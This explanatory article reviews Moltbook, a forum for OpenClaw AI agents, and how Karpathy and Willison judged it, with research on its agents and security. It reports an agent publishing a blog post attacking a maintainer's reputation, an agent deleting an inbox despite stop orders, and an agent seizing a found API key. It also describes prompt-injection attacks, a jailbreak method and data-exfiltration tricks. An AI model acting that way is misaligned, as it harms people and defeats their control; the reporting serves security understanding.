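# How Andrej Karpathy, Simon Willison and other AI figures reacted to Moltbook

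## What Moltbook was and how its agents came to post

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. Its rules let humans read but not post. Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, launched it on Wednesday 28 January 2026, and within three days its posts had spread widely on social media. It works much like Reddit. Agents post on topic boards called submolts, comment on one another's posts, vote them up or down, and earn a score called karma from the votes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and the software developer Simon Willison both wrote about it in those first days. Much of the argument that followed depends on details such as what made an agent post and who else could post in its name.

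### OpenClaw

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, uses tools and takes actions over many steps for its owner. For example, an agent can check its owner in for a flight on the airline's site, rather than just explain how to do it as a chatbot would. Most of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Owners run OpenClaw on their own hardware and send it instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram or Signal. OpenClaw sends the text to an outside model, from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or another company, and carries out the actions the model chooses. These can include sending email, buying things and running commands on the computer, depending on what the owner connects.

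The project's name changed several times, which can make early coverage confusing. Steinberger released the first version in November 2025 as Warelay, and by early January it was called Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic complained about the trademark, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, keeping the lobster theme, and then OpenClaw three days later. Moltbook opened while the project was called Moltbot and took its name from it.

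*How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) describes the plain text files that define an OpenClaw agent's character. The owner chooses the agent's name, tone and emoji in a first conversation. A file called SOUL.md holds its principles, including "have opinions" and "private things stay private", and another file describes the owner. The agent also keeps long-term notes and a daily log, and at the start of each session it reads the logs for that day and the day before. The language model retains nothing between sessions, so any apparent lasting personality on Moltbook comes from these files, all of which the owner can edit.

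Two more parts of OpenClaw made Moltbook possible. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. The heartbeat is a timer that starts the agent at intervals to work through a list of standing tasks, without a message from the owner.

### From a link to a post

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the joining instructions as they stood on 30 January. The owner sent the agent one line telling it to read the skill file, a page on moltbook.com, and follow the instructions there. The first commands in the file had the agent download four files onto the owner's machine. Further commands showed it how to register an account, read the forum, post, comment and open new submolts by sending requests directly to Moltbook's servers.

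When an agent registered, Moltbook issued it an API key, a long password that a program sends with each request. Moltbook then treated anything sent with that key as the agent's own work, without checking whether an agent was involved. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, showed that a person could send the same kind of request by hand and have the text appear as an agent's post. Wiz also found no limit on the rate of sign-ups, so a short script could register millions of accounts.

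The agent then gave its owner a claim link, and the owner confirmed the account with a tweet. The tweet tied the account to an X profile but did not show who or what would write the posts. Not every account went through this process. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional.

In the last step, the heartbeat, the skill file told the agent to add an entry to its list of standing tasks. If four hours or more had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a page of instructions from moltbook.com, follow it, and note the time. Schlicht gave NBC News a shorter interval, about 30 minutes. The two figures may be compatible, since the four-hour condition makes sense only if the timer goes off more often than that, but owners could also set their own schedule. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026)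 ran its agents every 20 minutes for a week, about 400 sessions each, with a fixed seven-step routine that began by checking notifications and answering comments. Because agents fetched the page again each time, whoever controlled moltbook.com could change what thousands of them did next without access to their owners' machines.

A human could therefore steer the agent, or stand in for it, at nearly every point. Before the agent joined, the owner wrote or approved the files that set its personality and interests. Afterwards the owner could rewrite the task list or message the agent and tell it what to post. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Lai, Woemmel and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, all of whom had configured their agents personally and given them guidance or source material. The researchers could interview only owners they could trace and who agreed to talk, so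 these owners probably took more trouble than most. An owner could also leave the default files alone and let the heartbeat run, in which case the model chose what to read and write without anyone approving it. Readers of the forum could not tell these cases apart, or tell any of them from a person using a script.

In February, Moltbook tried to keep humans out by adding a lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle in garbled text, which a language model can read faster than a person can. A person can still get past it by solving the puzzle by hand or having a script pass it to a language model (10a Labs, *When Agents Talk*, 2026). 10a Labs also found two spam campaigns in 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days. At their peak, the campaigns put up about 5,000 posts in one minute.

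The same design that let agents talk to each other left them open to prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a web page, an email or a forum post. It works because the model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's text in the same form and can't reliably tell them apart. An agent on Moltbook read strangers' text every time it visited, often on a machine that also held its owner's passwords and mail. 10a Labs classed 3,378 of the posts, about 1.5 percent, as explicitly malicious, including attempts to harvest credentials and to get agents to run commands on their owners' computers. The count includes these attempts whether or not any agent complied.

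### What the agent count measured

Willison's screenshot of Friday 30 January shows a count of 32,912 agents on Moltbook's front page. Karpathy put the number at about 150,000 when he wrote about the site. By late Saturday morning, the front-page counter showed 1,361,208, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Wiz's report of Monday 2 February gave 1.5 million, and two days later Dobuski (2026) reported more than 1.6 million in *An AI-only social network now has more than 1.6M 'users'*.

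These figures all count registrations, and most of the registered accounts had apparently never written anything. That Saturday, the front page also showed 31,674 posts and 232,813 comments, or 264,487 in total. Even if each had come from a different account, about 1.1 million accounts, or four in five, would have written nothing. Some of the growth came from bulk sign-ups. Neowin reported that one researcher's agent had registered 500,000 accounts.

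Wiz gained access to Moltbook's database and found about 17,000 human owners. Dividing 1.5 million accounts by 17,000 owners gives roughly 88 accounts each, the ratio that most later coverage repeated. This is a mean, which a few people registering huge numbers of accounts can raise substantially. If the 500,000 accounts in Neowin's report were among the 1.5 million, removing them lowers the ratio to about 59. Unclaimed accounts would also inflate it, since the division assigns them to owners who had nothing to do with them. The typical owner therefore probably ran far fewer than 88 agents. The 17,000 figure is more useful, as a rough measure of how many people had claimed an agent by then.

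As the number of sign-ups rose, people repeatedly used two terms from older debates about AI, "takeoff" and "singularity". A takeoff is a period in which AI capability grows very fast, in many accounts because AI systems have begun to improve themselves. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. The number of sign-ups is little evidence of either, because both concern what AI systems can do.

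### The open database

Schlicht said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for Moltbook. He described what he wanted and an AI system wrote the software, a practice known as vibe coding. Within days of the launch, at least two people independently found a serious security flaw in it.

404 Media, a technology news site, first reported on Saturday 31 January that an exposed database let anyone take control of the agents' accounts and post whatever they liked. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw, and Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) explains how it worked. Moltbook kept its data on Supabase, a hosted database service. Sites that use Supabase normally include a public key in the code of their web pages, where any visitor can find it. This is harmless as long as the database also has rules, known as row-level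 security, that limit which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave access to everything in the database, including the secret API key of every registered agent. 404 Media confirmed this by altering O'Reilly's own Moltbook account, with his permission. O'Reilly said that two database commands would have fixed the problem, and that he heard nothing for a day after reporting it.

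Gal Nagli of Wiz found the same security flaw separately, and his account, published on 2 February, gives a fuller list of what was exposed. About 4.75 million records were accessible, including about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API tokens, each of which would let a stranger post as the agent it belonged to. The records also included 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of these, agents had shared their owners' OpenAI keys in plain text, which exposed the owners' OpenAI accounts as well.

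Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the repair took a little over three hours and several attempts. The first two fixes closed the tables that held keys and private messages. Nagli then found he could still edit posts, and proved it by replacing the text of a live post with a note about his test. Moltbook blocked such edits at 00:44 on 1 February. Six minutes later, another exposed table turned up, with 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up early for a planned developer product. By 01:00, Moltbook had closed all the exposed tables.

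Write access was the most serious problem for anyone trying to judge what the agents were doing. Until that night, a stranger could have posted under any agent's name, or added a prompt injection to a popular post for thousands of agents to read on their next visit. Neither O'Reilly nor Wiz reported finding that anyone had done so. But the posts that made Moltbook famous date from before the repair, so nobody can now tell from the site alone which of them an agent wrote.

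### New owners and a quieter site

Both projects soon had the backing of large companies. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. The software remains open source and reached version 2.0 at the end of August. Steinberger was still at OpenAI in late October, when Cawley (2026) reported on his bill for one month's use of AI models in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and brought the team into its Superintelligence Labs.

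The site is still running but is much less active. Registrations had nearly stopped by the spring. Wieczorek recorded 2,852,409 agents on 3 March, and the front page showed 2,895,874 on 6 June, a gain of about 43,000 in three months. The site had once added more than a million in a day. By June the front page also showed how many agents had a verified human owner, which was 206,839, or about 7 percent of the total.

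The best measure of actual use comes from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which counted 184,909 agents that had written at least one post or comment on the site by 6 October. Lai and colleagues had counted 181,585 in separate crawls that ended on 15 June. If the two counts are comparable, only about 30 new agents a day began posting over the summer, which fits the "few tens per day" that De Marzo and colleagues report. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and has since fallen more than tenfold, but those that remain still publish roughly 10,000 posts a day.

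## Karpathy's "takeoff-adjacent" remark and how he qualified it

After his early years at OpenAI, Andrej Karpathy ran AI at Tesla. By January 2026 he had about 1.9 million followers on X, so any comment of his on Moltbook would have spread. This one got extra attention because he had spent the autumn saying that AI agents were overrated. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as a person at most intellectual work, was at least ten years away. He accused the industry of passing off "slop" as something amazing. According to *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025), he criticized agents most harshly, finding them unreliable and bad at using tools, and warned of more security breaches if companies built them carelessly.

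By January Karpathy had a higher opinion of agents, at least for programming. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". But he was still wary of large groups of them. In *A few random notes from Claude coding quite a bit* (2026), posted a few days before Moltbook took off, he called the "agent swarm" hype "too much for right now". So his followers had some reason to be surprised when he got excited about a website full of agents.

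### Two posts on one Friday

In his first post, which Axios' *No humans needed* dates to Friday 30 January, Karpathy called what was happening on Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". The full text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026), also describes people's agents as "self-organizing" on a Reddit-like site and discussing various topics, "even how to speak privately". Karpathy weakened the claim with "sci-fi" and "adjacent" and did not write that a takeoff had begun, though many readers overlooked both words.

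Karpathy's post included screenshots, from an X user called valens, of an agent asking for encrypted spaces that neither the server nor any human could read. Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026) quotes the agent's complaint that whenever agents coordinate they "perform for a public audience". However, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that the screenshots were fake. An X account that presented itself as the agent replied to Karpathy that its owner could read all its messages and that the encryption was meant to keep out third parties.

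Karpathy began the longer follow-up by saying that people were accusing him of overhyping the site. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, dates it to late the same Friday. The text fits that date, since Karpathy referred to the site as one that everyone had heard too much about "today" and put the number of agents at 150,000, between the front-page counts for Friday and late Saturday morning. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* also reports that Elon Musk quoted Karpathy's "long post" on Saturday, when Musk declared "the very early stages of the singularity".

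Karpathy called the site a security problem on Friday night, before the public knew about its worst security flaw. 404 Media reported the open database on Saturday, and Wiz published its findings on Monday 2 February, so neither report can have changed his mind. This timing rules out a common explanation for his change of tone. Futurism, for example, presents the follow-up as a retreat that came "as reality set in", after a backlash. The backlash had certainly started by Friday night, since Karpathy was answering it.

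### What he gave up and what he kept

Karpathy conceded that much of the activity on Moltbook was garbage, and listed spam, scams, "slop", cryptocurrency promotion and prompt injection attacks. He said that people had explicitly prompted or faked many of the posts to turn attention into advertising revenue. He acknowledged that others had set language models talking to each other before. He called the site "a dumpster fire" and told people not to run the software on their computers. He said he had run his own agent in an isolated computing environment, "and even then I was scared".

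Isolation protected Karpathy's computer but not the data that Moltbook held on its own servers. When O'Reilly went public about the database, he warned Karpathy by name that the key to his agent's account was among those exposed.

Karpathy stood by his claim about scale. He said he had never seen so many agents connected through a "global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad", meaning a shared place where agents write things that other agents later read. He called a network of this size "simply unprecedented".

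But his 150,000 was a count of registrations, and far fewer agents were taking part. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, collected every post they could reach on the morning of 2 February and found 17,417 agents posting or commenting, about 1 percent of the 1.5 million accounts that Wiz reported the same day. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists 25 agents in a simulated town from 2023, about 1,000 in Project Sid, and about 65,000 on Chirper.ai, an earlier social network for AI. Judged by active agents, Moltbook may not have been the largest such network on the weekend Karpathy called it unprecedented, though the Chirper.ai figure may also include idle accounts. Moltbook probably was the largest a few weeks later, when more than 120,000 accounts had written at least one post.

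I think his argument is better without the number. He wrote that each agent had its own context, data, knowledge, tools and instructions. Researchers had written the characters in the simulated town for a closed experiment. An OpenClaw agent belonged to a real person, so acting on something it read could have real consequences.

Karpathy explained the sharp disagreement over Moltbook by quoting a tweet from a few days earlier, which divided people into those who look at the "current point" and those who look at the "current slope". Someone who judges Moltbook by its current point sees mostly spam. Karpathy was judging by the slope, since agents were becoming more capable and more numerous, and he thought the "second order effects" of connecting them were very hard to predict.

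This is a reasonable way to think about a technology that is improving quickly, but it requires evidence of a trend, and a site that had been open for two days could not provide much. His better evidence was the improvement he had seen in coding agents since December. The argument is also hard to test, because he didn't say when the effects should appear or how to measure them. Moltbook itself soon declined, but he could fairly reply that he had been talking about networks of agents in general.

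He was more specific about what might go wrong, and named five possibilities:

- "viruses of text" that spread from agent to agent, as a prompt injection would if it told each agent that read it to post it again
- stronger jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training (he used the term "gain of function", from research that makes viruses more potent)
- "weird attractor states", meaning subjects or moods that conversations between models drift into wherever they start
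- "highly correlated botnet-like activity", in which many agents do the same thing at once, like a network of hijacked computers
- delusions or psychosis, in agents and in humans

He did not claim that any of these had happened. "It's very hard to tell, the experiment is running live," he wrote. He also said he didn't know whether a coordinated "skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, was on its way. He was certain only that the result was "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale".

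### Did he backtrack?

In the Associated Press story *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, published on 6 February, Huamani (2026) wrote that Karpathy "later backtracked his enthusiasm, calling it a 'dumpster fire'". That account is accurate about the site. Karpathy's first post gave no sign that he was afraid to run the software.

The AP's version is misleading about the larger claim. Karpathy ended the follow-up by conceding that "maybe" he was overhyping what people could see that day, but added that "I am not overhyping large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle". He even repeated the comparison with takeoff, calling Moltbook "the toddler version" of its early stages in many science-fiction stories. He thought the site was both terrible and important, and each outlet reported about half of that. The Daily Dot read the same long post in the opposite way to the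 AP, as an argument for "why this is all good rather than terrible", which is further from the text than the AP's version.

### Were the agents "self-organizing"?

Karpathy neither repeated nor withdrew the word "self-organizing" in the follow-up. It was fair in a loose sense, since agents were opening topic boards and filling them, at least some without a human approving each post. But the word normally implies that order arises because the members of a group respond to one another. Researchers have since tested whether that happened on Moltbook and found that it mostly did not.

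Li and colleagues asked whether taking part in Moltbook changed how agents wrote. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured how far apart the posts were. To test whether agents learned from votes, they took ten consecutive posts by each agent and picked out the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 30 percent. If an agent learned from votes, its next ten posts should move closer in meaning to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. On average they did neither, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

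Li and colleagues also tested whether commenting on someone else's post influenced what an agent wrote next. They compared the twenty posts an agent had written before the comment with the twenty it wrote afterwards, and the later posts were no closer in meaning to the one it had commented on. No lasting leaders emerged either. A handful of accounts drew far more attention than the rest on any given day, but those accounts changed from day to day. When the researchers asked on the site who its influential users were, the agents gave no consistent answer and made up some of their references.

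Li and colleagues treat every participant in this study as an AI agent, but people and scripts were posting too, and a script that publishes the same advertisement a thousand times will not learn from votes. Their results are therefore good evidence about Moltbook as it was, but weaker evidence about what agents could do on a site with fewer human and scripted posts.

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger dataset of 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days to 9 March. They found that 91.4 percent of post authors never returned to their own threads. In 85.6 percent of conversations, no reply ever received a reply. Reciprocity, the extent to which agents answered those who wrote to them, was 3.3 percent, against 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. Nearly two thirds of comments neither supported nor disputed the post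 above them.

The gap with human sites is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in these figures. Moltbook's interface did not let the researchers page through deep comment threads, so they missed some nested replies, which makes conversations look flatter and more one-sided. They re-collected 7,243 of the busiest threads to reduce the problem. The 22 percent at the bottom of the human range measures how often Twitter users follow each other back, not how often they reply to each other. The range for replies on Reddit starts at 30 percent. I still doubt that better data would close a gap of nearly ten to one.

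Their most telling evidence comes from the instruction files that agents fetched from moltbook.com. Using 41 archived copies, Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the instructions and traced three shifts in the site's activity to such changes. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day in early February. About a week later, posts rose to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. After 1 March, daily posts halved. Limits that Moltbook enforced, such as caps on posting, took effect immediately, but advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had no effect until it became a step in the agents' checklist.

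Much of the organization on Moltbook therefore came from whoever edited the checklist. This counts against Karpathy's word "self-organizing" but fits his phrase "highly correlated," because the agents changed their behavior together when that one file changed.

Hou and Ji's snapshot is the closest in time to Karpathy's post, and it gives his word the most support. They mapped replies as directed links from each commenter to the agent it was answering, which gave 161,320 links among the 17,417 agents. They then compared the network with published figures for human networks and with copies of itself whose links they had rewired at random. For its size, Moltbook had about as many links as a human network. It also divided into groups more tightly knit than chance would produce. But most links ran only one way, and a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all the replies.

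The groups are real, but we can't tell from a snapshot how they formed. Agents may have sought out others like themselves, or they may just have answered whatever was at the top of the page when their timers went off. Hou and Ji attribute the structure partly to the prompts and rules that humans had written, and conclude that Moltbook was "not a fully self-organizing AI society".

Lin and colleagues, cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues, studied more than 150,000 Moltbook agents and concluded that agents form communities around shared themes without human help. Zerhoudi and colleagues' own data make this hard to accept for the site as a whole. Agents mostly ignored the boards' stated subjects, and in 92.5 percent of communities the researchers found every topic in roughly equal proportions.

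### Claws, a house and a new job

Karpathy's interest in agents like these outlasted his interest in Moltbook. In February he bought a Mac Mini to experiment with what he called "Claws", meaning OpenClaw and programs like it. Willison soon adopted the term, and *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) quotes Karpathy's short essay on the subject. Karpathy was "a bit sus'd to run OpenClaw specifically" but loved the concept. In his view, agents had added a layer on top of language models, and Claws added another on top of agents to handle scheduling, memory and the coordination of tools. With the same caution he had shown in January, he liked the look of NanoClaw, a smaller program with a core of about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for him to read and check. By default it ran everything in containers, which limit what a program can reach on the computer.

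He described his own Claw in an interview published on 20 March, No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026). He had built it in January, during what he called "a period of claw psychosis", and named it Dobby. He told it that he thought he had Sonos speakers and asked it to find them. Within about three prompts, it searched his home network, found that the speakers had no password, worked out how to control them and played music in his study. Dobby went on to replace six apps, running the lights, heating, shades, pool and security system, and it sent him a WhatsApp message when a delivery truck pulled up.

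Karpathy had not given Dobby access to his email or calendar. He said the software was "still very new and rough around the edges" and he didn't want to give it full access to his digital life, though he also blamed a lack of time. The limit is slightly odd given that Dobby already controlled his security cameras, though email is a much easier route for prompt injection than a light switch because it is full of text from strangers.

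In the interview, he also described what he had come to want from a large network of agents, a "swarm" on the internet that would work together to improve language models. He thought it might even "run circles around" the leading labs. Contributors would submit changes to the code that trains a model. Finding a good change might take thousands of failed attempts, but checking one takes little work, because anyone can train the model with it and see whether the result improves, so the agents would not need to trust one another. Moltbook's only check on quality, by contrast, was voting, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3 percent of comments never received an upvote.

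The host, Sarah Guo, asked why he was not doing this work at one of the leading labs. He replied that people at the labs have a large financial stake in the technology and feel pressure about what they can say. He said he felt more "aligned with humanity" outside them. He also worried that his judgment would drift if he stayed away from the newest systems too long, and said he might go back. In May he joined Anthropic, whose Claude models ran many of the agents on Moltbook.

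He appears to have said nothing more about Moltbook in public since that Friday in January. In the No Priors interview, which lasted more than an hour, he and Guo talked at length about OpenClaw and agents working in groups, but neither mentioned the site.

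## Willison's writing on Moltbook and OpenClaw

Simon Willison wrote less than Karpathy about where networks of agents might lead and much more about the software they ran on. He is an independent developer who co-created Django, a framework for building websites, and created Datasette, a data analysis tool that investigative journalists use. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union*, a podcast interview from April 2026, he said he partly regretted the name because the reliable fix for SQL injection doesn't work on language models.

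Willison first wrote about the risk of a rogue digital assistant in April 2023 and kept collecting cases. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw), his June 2025 essay, lists fourteen products that attackers could have used to steal data, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator in February 2025. Researchers kept reporting such vulnerabilities, and vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, which may be one reason the problem got little attention outside the security world.

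### The post of 30 January

"Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now" is more cheerful than that history would suggest. Willison called the site "wildly creative" and told readers he could hear them rolling their eyes. He first praised the installation, because a page of written instructions served as the installer. He added in brackets that skills can also "steal your crypto".

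Willison enjoyed browsing the site but called a lot of it "the expected science fiction slop", with agents pondering consciousness and identity. He found more value in the board m/todayilearned, where agents posted practical discoveries. In his main example, an agent reported that its owner, Shehbaj, had given it control of his Android phone.

Shehbaj had installed a skill for operating Android and connected his Pixel 6 through Tailscale, which joins devices into a private network. The agent, running on a distant server, could then send commands through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool for controlling a phone from a computer. The agent read the accessibility tree, a structured description of the text and buttons on the screen, and responded with taps, swipes and typing. It opened Google Maps as a test, then scrolled through TikTok, where it found videos about airport crushes and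 Texas skating crews. The post linked to a setup guide, which Willison called "really useful".

Doubts about who was writing on Moltbook matter less for practical posts like this one. The musings of a supposedly conscious machine lose most of their interest if a person typed them, but whether a guide to controlling a phone works doesn't depend on who wrote it. The example also shows how much access some owners were giving to agents that might read strangers' posts several times a day.

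In Willison's favorite post, an agent wrote that it couldn't explain how the PlayStation 2's disc protection worked because its output went wrong when it tried. It thought the problem might be specific to Claude Opus 4.5. Willison guessed that the agent had run into Anthropic's content filtering.

Willison warned that, because agents followed whatever instructions they fetched from Moltbook, "we better hope" the site's owner never turned on its users or lost control of it. News of the open database came the next day. Near the end of his piece, he admitted that he had not been "brave enough" to install OpenClaw. He wrote that newer models were better at refusing malicious instructions, but still "a very long way from being guaranteed safe".

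People could easily share the headline without his warnings. Even on Willison's own blog, the post's entry in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"* (Willison, 2026) contains only the headline and an opening paragraph about OpenClaw's popularity, ending just before his first warning. Anyone who saw only that entry could reasonably have taken the post for a recommendation.

He qualified the headline within days in his January newsletter, *LLM digest* (simonw, 2026), which went only to paying sponsors until he made it public on 2 March. He called Moltbook "best seen as an art project" and was glad the headline had included "right now", since spam and cryptocurrency scams had already swamped the interesting posts.

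### Why he expected a disaster

Willison's security argument starts from the weakness behind prompt injection, which is that models can't distinguish their owner's orders from a stranger's text. Developers label the parts of a model's input, but *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* (Willison, 2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the style of a passage mattered more than its label. They added a few lines to a request for a guide to making cocaine, written in the style of a model's private reasoning and stating that policy allowed this if the user was wearing green. This could cause models such as gpt-oss-20b to override their safety training.

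The weakness becomes dangerous when an agent has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In his standard example, a stranger emails an assistant that manages someone's email, claiming that the owner promised them the latest sales projections, and the assistant replies with the figures. *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (Willison, 2025) includes a less obvious attack on agents in Notion, a workplace notes program. A PDF contained instructions in white text on a white background, telling the agent to copy a client list into a web address and search for that address, which sent the list to the attacker's server.

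An OpenClaw agent with access to its owner's email has all three parts of the trifecta before it visits Moltbook. Moltbook adds more untrusted text and a public place where the agent can be tricked into revealing private data. Some owners bought a separate Mac Mini to run the agent so that a mistake couldn't destroy their main computer. Willison pointed out that they still connected the agent to their private email, so their data remained at risk.

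Willison considers even 99 percent effectiveness at filtering out malicious instructions "a failing grade", since attackers can keep trying until something works. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 would get past such a filter. He thinks the only reliable defense is to remove one of the three parts, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

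That is hard to do without losing what people like about OpenClaw. The 30 January post mentions a man whose agent negotiated with several dealers by email and bought him a car, which it could not have done without sending messages. Another agent received a voice message it couldn't read, so it converted the file, found an OpenAI key and used it to have the recording transcribed. This is impressive, but an agent that looks for credentials to finish a task is alarming to expose to strangers' instructions.

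Willison regarded the demand as proven. OpenClaw had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, on 30 January and 196,000 by 15 February. Stars only show interest, but users also had to put effort into setting up the program. Willison wrote that the "billion dollar question" was whether anyone could build a safe version. He thought the most promising idea was CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind proposal for planning an agent's actions from the owner's request alone and restricting what untrusted data can affect. However, he had yet to see a convincing implementation.

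His prediction also depends on how people behave when nothing goes wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), a December post, discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger borrowed the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it for organizations that ignore a safety rule without consequence and gradually come to treat the unsafe practice as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers had come to accept damage to the booster rocket seals seen on earlier flights. Willison expected the same with agents, because each month without a catastrophe encouraged people to connect agents to more of their lives.

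On 5 January, more than three weeks before Moltbook opened, Willison predicted on the podcast *Oxide and Friends* that 2026 would bring a "Challenger disaster" in coding agent security. By the end of the month, he thought OpenClaw was the most likely cause.

This argument treats a quiet period as a stage on the way to disaster, so a lack of disasters can never count against it. A deadline makes the prediction more testable, but Willison had been too early before. In August 2025, the notes for a podcast he appeared on mentioned his prediction of a major breach within six months. The six months ended around the time of Moltbook's launch, and in May he was still waiting for the disaster. He also never defined how bad an incident would have to be to count. The closest he came was telling *The Economist* in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this".

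### February: Docker, slop and two agents out of control

Two days after writing that he hadn't dared to install OpenClaw, Willison was running it. His notes of 1 February explain how he ran it on his Mac in Docker, a program that runs software in containers. This was a sensible precaution, but his point about the Mac Mini also applies, since a container can't protect an email account that the user connects to the agent. In an October 2025 talk called "Living dangerously with Claude", he had already described getting enormous value from coding agents with few restrictions while worrying deeply about the risks.

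The next day *The New York Times* published a story on Moltbook by Cade Metz, who had contacted Willison after reading his post. "Most of it is complete slop," Willison told the paper. He said the bots were acting out science fiction scenarios from their training data, and that some owners might be telling theirs to post misleading things. He still saw the bots as evidence that agents had become much more capable in recent months.

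In his note on the interview, *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison writes that Metz sent him some points to check, one of which described him as "intrigued" by the way the bots coaxed each other into talking like fictional machines. Willison suggested "entertained" instead, because he had seen other projects produce the same thing, and the newspaper used his word. The small change separates him from Karpathy, who had found the agents' behavior "incredible".

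On 12 February Willison wrote about a more serious incident involving an OpenClaw agent. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, had submitted a minor performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request after it became clear that an AI had written it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. It later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about those submissions.

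Shambaugh said the agent had tried to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. Willison asked owners not to let their agents do this. He thought an OpenClaw bot might well behave this way unprompted, but noted that its owner could also easily have told it to. The bot's anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh.

On 23 February Willison quoted Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, who had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting her inbox and kept going after she sent several messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her Mac Mini to end it. The cause was compaction, in which an agent replaces a long conversation with a summary when it runs short of space. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

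Neither case is an example of the lethal trifecta, because no outsider planted instructions or stole data. Willison later made the same distinction between accidental damage by agents and prompt injection, which he called "the one I worry about more". But Yue's account fits the normalization of deviance, because the agent's success on a small test inbox gave her the confidence to try it on the real one.

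On 21 February, Willison wrote that Karpathy's word "Claw" was becoming a term of art for agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and can act on direct instructions and schedule tasks. By then he was treating OpenClaw as one product in a category. Larger companies soon began to offer similar features, and on 25 February he noted that Anthropic had added remote control and scheduled tasks to its products within about a day.

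### Waiting for the disaster

In April, Willison discussed the demand for digital assistants again on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast. *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) records his view that people want one enough to overlook the security problems and put up with a difficult installation. He estimated that hundreds of thousands had done so. He also repeated a friend's comparison of OpenClaw to a Tamagotchi, a 1990s electronic pet, with the Mac Mini as its aquarium.

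On 20 May Willison wrote in *Notes* about Gemini Spark, a personal agent that Google had announced as a hosted service connected to Gmail, Calendar and other apps. Google promised to run each task in a fresh, isolated virtual machine, check outgoing traffic for sensitive data and keep passwords away from the agent. The traffic checks address the part of the trifecta that Willison thought easiest to remove. But he wrote that without bulletproof protection Spark could become a top candidate for the disaster "that we still haven't seen".

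The best evidence against Willison's pessimism came in June, from a test in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw agent and trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails. If those attempts were a fair sample of what attackers can do, the success rate would very probably be below 1 in 2,000. Willison was surprised, and agreed that the labs' training was making such attacks much harder. But he replied that the result did not guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated method, and he still advised against using agents where an attack could do irreversible damage.

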